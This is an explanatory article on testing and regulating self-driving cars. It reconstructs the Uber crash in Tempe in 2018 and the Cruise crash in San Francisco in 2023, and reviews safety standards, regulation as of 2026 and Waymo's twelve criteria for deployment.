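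Liu and colleagues then gave Autoware two tests. The first resembles a driving licence exam, with 14 common situations at several levels of difficulty, and Autoware passed six. In one case that the testers rated low-risk, a pedestrian crossed 14.7 metres ahead of the car, which braked too late and too gently to avoid a collision. In the second test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a bug that froze the car in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. Autoware's developers then fixed it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems like Waymo's, so its crash rate can't be used to estimate theirs.

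The Michigan researchers included common situations partly because a study they cite found that more than 90% of driverless-car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that holds generally, a test of only unusual events would miss most crashes.

The team tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving on the Mcity track, and it passed all ten cases, which covered two situations. A car that fails one case in ten on average would still have a 35% chance of passing all ten. The Michigan experiments all took place in simulation or on closed tracks, and none compared a predicted crash rate with a fleet's record on public roads.

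### Finding and generating rare scenes

A company that wants to add a missing event to its models or training data needs examples of it. Recordings may already contain some, but they are hard to find. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people inspect 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets over eight months and mark 90 rare categories, such as wheelchairs, police officers and temporarily invalid signs. The 30 rarest categories each appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images set aside for training and validation, and some appeared in fewer than 50.

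They then tested how well existing AI models could find these images from a written description, a method that, even if it worked perfectly, could find only what someone had thought to look for. The best model scored 14.27% on mean average precision, where 100% means every search lists all the relevant images before any irrelevant one. Searches for medical staff returned ambulances, and searches for fog returned dirty windscreens. Extra training on the dataset raised a different model's score from 9.14% to 12.06%.

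Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, describes a more automated approach in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). Its Meteor tool finds a failure in the company's recordings, proposes a cause, and searches for similar scenes to check it. A second tool, Genario, generates photo-realistic variants with different weather, lighting and obstacles for training. Mobileye gives no figures for how much this improves its cars. It also sets aside "black swans", combinations so unusual that they will probably never recur, though in a heavy tail those could account for much of the remaining risk.

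Generated images can also reveal failures. In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) kept the vehicle in a photograph unchanged and had an image generator redraw everything around it. They steered the generator towards surroundings that would confuse an object detector. The detector failed on 6.58% of the resulting images, by missing the vehicle, mislabelling it or reporting objects that weren't there. Failures persisted when the researchers changed the car's colour or turned the image into a video. But some images contained unnatural objects or road markings, so not every failure shows a situation a car could meet. The researchers also did not test on roads.

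Researchers have tried to make generated traffic more realistic by starting from crashes. *RCG* (2025) uses data from real crashes to score generated scenes and favour the more plausible ones. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) begins with the moment of impact and works backwards to movements that could have led to it.

Dashcam videos offer real scenes from many more places than company fleets cover. A single camera can't show how large or far away things are, so Ghosh and colleagues matched their roadworks videos to Google Street View images with known locations to recover the scale. To check the reconstructions, they replayed each human driver's route in the simulator. The drivers had got through without incident, so a low score probably meant a faulty reconstruction. Only 2,201 of 4,244 scenes passed. This check may also discard some of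 the most useful scenes, because the simulator lowers the score for hard braking and near misses even when the driver did the right thing.

Removing all the other traffic barely improved the planners' scores, which suggests that the road layouts caused most of the difficulty. After training on scenes from one city, one of the weakest planners improved on scenes from all 17, and it improved further when trained on more cities. These gains were all in simulation, where the other cars can't respond to a flagger. Ghosh and colleagues say that whether their scores predict how a planner would do on the road is still an open problem.

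### Driving models that reason

Liu and Feng also suggest reducing how often cars get into danger, for instance with roadside sensors that cover a car's blind spots. They caution that the added delay and complexity can make a car's decisions worse.

They also suggest building cars that can reason about situations missing from their data. People learn to drive in under a hundred hours, helped by the wider knowledge of the world that Koopman describes. Models trained on vast amounts of text and images might supply similar knowledge, although Liu and Feng warn that these models sometimes make things up. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) combines this kind of reasoning with predicting the car's actions, specifically for the long tail. Its developers have tested it in simulation and in vehicles. Ghosh and colleagues point out that researchers generally evaluate driving models of this type on recordings from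 company fleets. These recordings contain few rare situations, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could cope with a flagger.

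## The Uber crash of 2018 and the Cruise crash of 2023

Detailed records of two crashes let investigators reconstruct, to fractions of a second, how an automated driving system hurt someone. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. Investigators found no failed sensor or computer in either automated car.

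### Tempe, second by second

KPBS (2019) named the woman as Elaine Herzberg, 49. Just before 10 pm she was walking across a lit, dry road, 380 feet from the nearest pedestrian crossing. Uber's car, a modified Volvo SUV, was approaching at about 44 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the car's record in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

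Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its past positions and from a goal typical of its type. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", which it treated as standing still. It also gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could predict their path from their past positions if it had labelled them a pedestrian throughout. Whenever a label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.

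| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
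| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its path |

The sensors detected her from about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, and it didn't predict that she would be in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later she had walked too far into the lane for that to work.

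The designers had not included a category for someone crossing the road where there is no crossing. The software made this omission much more dangerous by discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions. Those positions showed something moving steadily towards the car's lane, so software that kept them could have predicted a collision without settling on a label.

### False alarms and late braking

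The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, took no action for one second. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of gravitational acceleration, or a very sudden increase in braking. In such cases the software waited while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began.

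Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. Suppose the software falsely detects an emergency once every 1,000 miles, and a real one occurs once every 100,000. About 99% of its alarms would be false, and a car that braked hard for every alarm would do so needlessly 100 times for each real emergency. Other drivers might hit it from behind. This had already happened to Uber's test cars 25 times in 18 months of automated driving, although that count doesn't show how often needless braking was to blame. Waiting a second allows many false alarms to clear, but a car going 45 mph travels 66 feet in that time.

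For the remaining alarms, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These speeds don't include the effect of any lag in the brakes.

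Braking earlier would have achieved far more, and the car would not have needed to brake hard. When it was 243 feet away, 3.9 seconds before impact, a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s², less than half of Uber's emergency threshold, would have stopped it in time. A label that keeps changing is a sign that the software has not identified the object, and slowing down a little in response does little harm if the alarm is false. Uber's software had no such intermediate response to changing labels.

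The Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians. Uber switched this off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

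### The operator, and what Uber changed

Uber relied on the operator to respond during the one-second delay. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

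The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators contributed, as did Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. People are bad at watching automation that rarely fails, and Uber had made the job harder about five months before the crash by going from two operators per car to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings.

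Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test a week later. When the company resumed in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. It also set up a separate safety department. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay, even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on as well.

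In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. The test cars were by then driving at little more than half their former top speed, so the false-alarm report is weak evidence about faster roads.

Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Uber had sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020.

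### San Francisco: before the impact

Cruise (2024) published two reviews of its 2023 crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed the company's dealings with regulators, and the consultancy Exponent reviewed the engineering. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines from both reviews and drew harsher conclusions.

The Cruise car was waiting at a red light with nobody inside. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. After their light turned green, a pedestrian stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

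The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that accelerating towards someone on a crossing may have broken California law, and that it left less time to deal with a surprise.

Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software also predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not use these predictions. The planner checked whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether they might hit each other.

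The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its bonnet and roof, then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. By then the Cruise car's software was tracking her only intermittently. She landed 21.5 feet ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car began braking half a second after she landed, when it detected something in front of it, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Only 2.9 seconds separated the two collisions, and at night people take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard and at least another 1.1 to stop from that speed. The comparison is fair if the car is meant to replace an average driver, but companies also promote these systems for their fast reactions. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had sent the command to brake as soon as she landed in its lane. This is hard to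 reconcile with Exponent's summary, which suggests that the car might not have avoided her even by reacting to the first collision, two seconds before she landed.

### San Francisco: the pullover

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, with her underneath it, and started moving again 0.05 seconds later.

Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision according to what they had hit, which part of the car had made contact, and how severe the impact was. In this case, the car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision and pulled over to the outermost lane after a side collision. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in front of it. If the way is clear, it is a reasonable response to a glancing blow because it keeps the car from blocking traffic. San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars blocking streets and emergency crews.

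The software used the object's tracked position just before contact to work out where the impact had occurred. The woman was so low and close that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Even with this error, the car should have stayed put because it was already in the outermost lane, but it moved because of a second error, a wrong label for the edge of that lane in Cruise's digital map.

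The car dragged her at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped after about 20 feet only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a mechanical fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. Remote assistance staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

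Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on. Koopman recommends that a car stay still after a collision until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it, and that it briefly wait for remote staff even if it holds up traffic. This rule doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing how a person might end up under the car.

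### What Cruise told regulators

A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew of it before the company began briefing officials that day, and notes from one preparatory meeting described it as the biggest issue. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and let officials ask questions. Poor internet connections probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings, including those with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The Cruise employees present did not mention the dragging. The shorter video that journalists saw left it out, as did Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA.

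Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car and ignored the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel found poor judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but no proof that anyone had meant to mislead them. The firm worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. But in a November 2024 settlement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

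On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because it had not disclosed the dragging at the first meeting. It then halted its driverless cars everywhere and recalled the software in 950 of them. The update changed how the cars detect and respond to collisions, and Cruise said a car with the new version would have stayed where it was. Axios reported in *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) that the chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

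Cruise offered California's utilities commission $75,000 to settle a case over the same omissions and eventually paid $112,500. It also paid NHTSA $1.5 million. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Koopman thinks poor disclosure, more than the crash, forced Cruise off the road in 2023. The crash alone might have led to a shorter pause, though nobody can test that.

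### Whether more miles would have exposed the faults

Uber's fleet had already driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing the road where there was no crossing, and Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train them for it. Uber therefore knew about the situation, but its prediction software did not properly account for it.

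More laps would have brought more such encounters, but someone would have had to examine what the software did in them to find a fault. If the operator brakes or the pedestrian waits, the lap ends safely and the wrong prediction stays in the log. Anyone checking the design against a list of what pedestrians do could have found the omission without driving. Testers might also have discovered the changing labels if they had sent one of the dummies across the track with a bicycle in front of a car driving itself.

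Cruise's fault was much rarer. The company had driven more than five million miles before the crash without injuring a pedestrian. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this fault could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the formula for missed surprises, a fleet driving five million miles would miss such a fault 61% of the time at the higher rate and 95% at the lower one. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault once, the fleet would have needed to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles, and the fault would probably have injured someone when it appeared.

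Simulation could have replaced many of those miles, but only if someone had thought to simulate a person lying close in front of the car. Cruise ran extensive simulations of comparable cases in the three weeks after the crash, once it knew what to look for. The map error was easier to find, because checking the map didn't require a collision.

The car's acceleration towards a pedestrian in its lane came from the ordinary way the software used its predictions, so it also didn't depend on a rare event and could have happened whenever someone was slow to clear a crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation two weeks after the crash and, in its *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), asked Cruise for data on whether its cars were taking enough care around people in the road.

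## The safety standards, and how Waymo decides to remove the driver

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers parts that malfunction, such as a sensor that fails or a computer that crashes. Neither the Uber car nor the Cruise car had such a fault, so the standard offers little protection against what they did. Two newer standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, cover cars that work as designed and still do something dangerous, but neither sets a minimum accuracy score.

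A useful score would be hard to choose. Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg and tracked her until the crash, which many tests of object detection would count as a success. A score also covers only the situations in the test. A maximum crash rate would be closer to what people care about, but RAND calculated that no company could drive enough miles before release to measure its crash rate. The standards therefore set out what developers must investigate and justify, and leave them to propose most of the numbers.

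### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in 2022, covers "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in a design or limits on its performance that become dangerous under particular conditions. Developers must show that the remaining risk from these, and from foreseeable misuse, is not unreasonable. The standard sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

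| | The car copes | The car is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers know about it** | A pedestrian on a marked crossing | A road worker's hand-held stop sign, if tests show that the car sometimes ignores it |
| **Developers don't know about it** | A pedestrian in a strange costume, for whom the car stops anyway | A person lying against the front of a Cruise car, before October 2023 |

Developers address known hazards by improving the car or narrowing its operating limits until they can justify the remaining risk. They look for unknown hazards through road driving, simulation and analysis until they have evidence that the ones they haven't found are rare enough. They must also keep watching for new hazards after release.

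Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate how often situations that nobody has seen before will appear. If testers drive *n* miles and meet *k* kinds of surprise exactly once each, they can expect to meet new kinds at a rate of about *k*/*n* per mile.

In Koopman's example of a billion test miles, if there were 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would turn up exactly once, so the estimated rate of new surprises would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would turn up exactly once, and the estimate would be 0.99 new surprises per million miles. The estimate therefore distinguishes the easy case from the heavy tail. It works only if the test roads resemble the roads where the car will operate and someone notices the surprises.

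### An argument instead of a score

Koopman led the writing of UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that a car is acceptably safe as a driverless taxi in Phoenix. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the car never moves off after a collision while someone is underneath it. The developer explains why each claim should hold and supplies evidence, such as track tests with dummies.

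A reviewer can then look for ways a claim could be false. In Cruise's case, a reviewer could have asked what happens if the lidar can't see the person. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an assessment by someone independent of the people who built the case.

UL 4600 requires the developer to track measurements after release that could show a claim to be wrong. This is useful for rare events because a single car driving off with someone underneath it disproves the claim, even if the fleet's crash rate has barely changed. But the standard doesn't set how low the risk must be, and a well-organised safety case can still rest on a false assumption.

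### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation does have a numerical target. Regulators ask that each kind of system failure that could destroy an airliner occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure and divided that rate equally among them.

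Engineers show that hardware meets the target by combining the failure rates of its parts, including backups. They don't calculate a comparable rate for software, so the target doesn't provide a test score for a program. Instead, aviation standards require stricter development and checking for software whose failure would do more harm.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed a similar number for cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, with one death per billion hours. At 30 mph, that is one death per 30 billion miles, or about 110 a year if these cars did all the driving in America. Because they rounded up the human death rate, their target is about 330 times safer than recent American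 driving, rather than a thousand times.

The two targets are the same number, but aviation's applies to each of about 100 kinds of failure, while Mobileye's covers all deaths together. However, one aviation failure can kill hundreds of people.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that collecting enough miles to prove their target was impractical. They proposed formal rules for the planning software instead, including a minimum distance from the car in front:

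*d* = *v*ᵣ*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*ᵣ + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *v*𝒻²/(2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *t* is the rear car's response time. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to *a* during that time and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than *B*. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with *t* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the rear car must stay about 40 metres back. It cannot hit the front car as long as those assumptions hold, but on ice a car may not be able to brake at 4 m/s². The rule also depends on the car perceiving its surroundings correctly, so it would not have corrected Uber's changing labels.

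A developer can also set a target by comparing the car with a model of a good driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two approaches allowed by ISO 34502, a standard for testing cars in chosen scenarios. One sets a maximum rate of dangerous behaviour, and the other requires the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human could prevent. British law has taken the second approach.

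### The legal tests in late 2026

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel "safely and legally" without human control. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer with them than without them. British courts already judge human drivers by the "careful and competent" standard, which excludes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The standard is therefore stricter than the average driver's record, though the Act doesn't translate it into a crash rate.

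The Department for Transport opened a consultation on the draft principles on 17 June 2026 (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), there are ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September. Officials will use the final version to authorise vehicles and to review each fleet's performance every year. The benchmark is already law, but the system for applying it is unfinished. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

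The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must present a safety case, run a safety management system and show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk. The regulation is not yet in force. The treaty behind it gives governments six months from formal notice to object, a period that runs to at least late December. Even then, the regulation will not bind countries that object or opt out, according to a United Nations (2026) notice. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they are a beginning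 and do not definitively validate the technology.

The United States doesn't belong to that treaty, and its federal government doesn't approve cars before sale. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* describes how manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these standards mainly assume a human driver and that NHTSA polices automated cars through investigations and recalls. Transport Topics (2026) reports that NHTSA is also removing some requirements written for human drivers so that more self-driving cars can reach the road. States add their own rules, and some, such as California, require permits.

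In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about self-driving cars that get in the way of emergency crews. It called this a "functional insufficiency", the term from ISO 21448, and declined to treat it as a rare edge case. But Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the letter sets no performance standard. NHTSA asked developers to bring solutions to meetings and warned that it would continue to use its enforcement powers. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would go further by requiring manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

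### Waymo's twelve criteria

The United States therefore has no federal test for when a company may remove the driver. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide. Waymo's goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase the ISO standards also use. The company had already built its process around that goal by the time of *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

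*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) divides the hazards into those in the car's equipment, those in its driving, and those in running the service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to judge a new release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
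| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in simulated emergencies that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff must recover |
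| Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and in driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how fast new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve serious known risks on time |
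| Field safety | Monitoring after release, with the power to suspend the service |

Several criteria address rare situations directly. The Good–Turing estimate uses the kind of evidence given by the rate at which new high-severity situations turn up, although Waymo describes its own assessment of unknown high-severity situations as qualitative. In the bug review, Waymo also assumes the worst plausible outcome, so a bug that has done no harm so far can still count as serious.

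To predict how a release will perform, Waymo combines tests of the new software with data from earlier versions that it still considers relevant. This means it doesn't have to start counting miles from zero after every update, but the prediction depends on Waymo's judgment that the old miles still apply.

Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before each review, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

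Waymo's managers weigh the twelve results together because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single score. No criterion automatically overrides the others, but single events have blocked a whole deployment in the past.

### Simulated crashes against an attentive driver

Waymo has published the most detail about its collision avoidance test. In each simulated scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car must brake or swerve. Waymo compares the car's performance with that of a modeled driver who is sober and watching the danger, which it calls NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict). Kusano and colleagues say that no real driver performs this well, because everyone sometimes looks away.

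The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear, and Waymo fitted that timing to recordings of people who were watching the road. The model then brakes, swerves left or swerves right, and Waymo counts whichever gives the best outcome, although a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcomes. Waymo also gives the model a faster response when the danger involves a pedestrian or cyclist, which makes those tests harder for the car to pass.

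For its driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. It divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the car had to have no more collisions, and no more crashes likely to cause serious injury, than the model, so good results with cars could not offset bad ones with pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed but do not give the margin.

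The simulator runs the actual driving software, mostly on sensor data that Waymo recorded on a test track. To check the simulator's results, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies and required the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as occurred there. Waymo accepted one new release even though it had more simulated collisions with pedestrians than its predecessor. The extra collisions occurred because the new release braked early and hard, while the older version braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious.

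Waymo looked for gaps in its collection of scenarios by reviewing 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over. In each case, a simulation predicted that the car would otherwise have crashed in a conflict that someone else started. The collection had no equivalent for 106 of the cases (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the share missing from the next set of cases would be a better measure of progress. That share would still be close to 25% if the tail of rare situations is heavy.

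The test's scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur, so it can't produce a crash rate like the Michigan method's. The test leaves out sensor failures, emergencies that the car itself causes and most of what happens after the first conflict, so it probably wouldn't have caught Cruise's pullover, although other parts of Waymo's process might have.

Waymo has also tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, over ten years. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) put the software in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. The software prevented 12 of 16 crashes, and the NIEON model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. A difference of two crashes is small, but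 the software also did better than the model on injury risk in every case. The study first appeared in 2022, so its results describe older software.

### A model that also anticipates danger

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD is meant to represent a careful, competent driver who avoids danger as well as reacting to it. This matters because a car can respond quickly to an emergency that a better driver would have seen coming. The Cruise car, for instance, sped up towards a pedestrian who was still in its lane.

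*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The simulated driver keeps estimating where another car will go, and at first assumes that the car will obey the rules of the road. If the car starts to drift across the centre line, the simulated driver considers more dangerous paths the car might take. Once the accumulated evidence that its current plan is failing passes a threshold, the simulated driver chooses a new plan from a limited number of options. The time this evidence takes to accumulate helps the model reproduce human response times.

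The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how humans behave when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into the lane. They then tested it without further adjustment on a third situation, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. They report that it closely matched human responses in all three. This is some evidence that the model generalises, but three situations are a small sample of what drivers face, and the researchers programmed the relevant traffic norms separately for each one. Waymo says ReD can run automatically on thousands of scenarios.

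### Expanding by stages

When the Safety Board approves a release, it also decides where and how much the cars may drive. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. Staff then compare the cars' performance with the predictions.

The caps limit the harm a bad release can do, but they won't reveal very rare faults. If a first stage covered a million miles, it would have a 90% chance of missing a fault that shows up once every ten million miles, the higher of Cruise's two estimates for its own fault.

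Waymo changed its test when it moved from the suburb of Chandler to San Francisco. Kusano and colleagues found that groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. In San Francisco and central Phoenix, people on scooters and skateboards passed close to the car at high speed 17 times as often as in Chandler. Waymo added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd, rides a scooter off a crossing or jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry. It also reran the entire test in simulated light fog.

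State regulators control some of these steps. According to a January 2026 filing by Waymo, California's DMV approved a larger operating area in November 2025, and the company then needed the utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan.

### Remote assistance and the cautious stop

A Waymo car's driving software can send a request for help to a person when a situation is unclear. Staff see the car's camera views and answer a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggest a route around an obstacle. The software, not the staff, controls the steering and braking, and it can reject a suggestion that it classifies as unsafe.

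This arrangement works for the flagger at the red light, because the car can wait several seconds for an answer. It can't help when a person lands in front of the car less than a second before impact. It also depends on the car recognising that it is unsure. The Cruise car misclassified its collision and began to pull over before remote staff had connected.

Many cars may also need help at once. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight people are busy answering on average. If a power cut makes every car ask every five minutes, that rises to 100. Something similar happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, which Tandon and colleagues cite. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some ask for confirmation first. The company said that a surge of these requests caused a backlog, and stationary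 cars added to the congestion.

Waymo's criterion on impeded progress is meant to keep a car from making a cautious stop, its minimal risk condition, whenever it is uncertain. The company sets target rates for stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, and retrievals of cars by staff. It also estimates how many crashes the stops might cause. NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes suggests that the agency doesn't think developers have solved this problem.

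### Objections to Waymo's process

One objection is that beating the average human driver is too low a bar. Waymo answers that its NIEON model is always sober and attentive, and that the company tightens the targets over time. That answer covers only emergencies that others start. For its overall crash rate, Waymo uses a benchmark based on human crashes, adjusted to make the comparison fair. A car could therefore beat the attentive model in emergencies and still cause crashes that a careful driver would avoid. Waymo's separate criteria for traffic rules and vulnerable road users close part of that gap, and ReD could close more.

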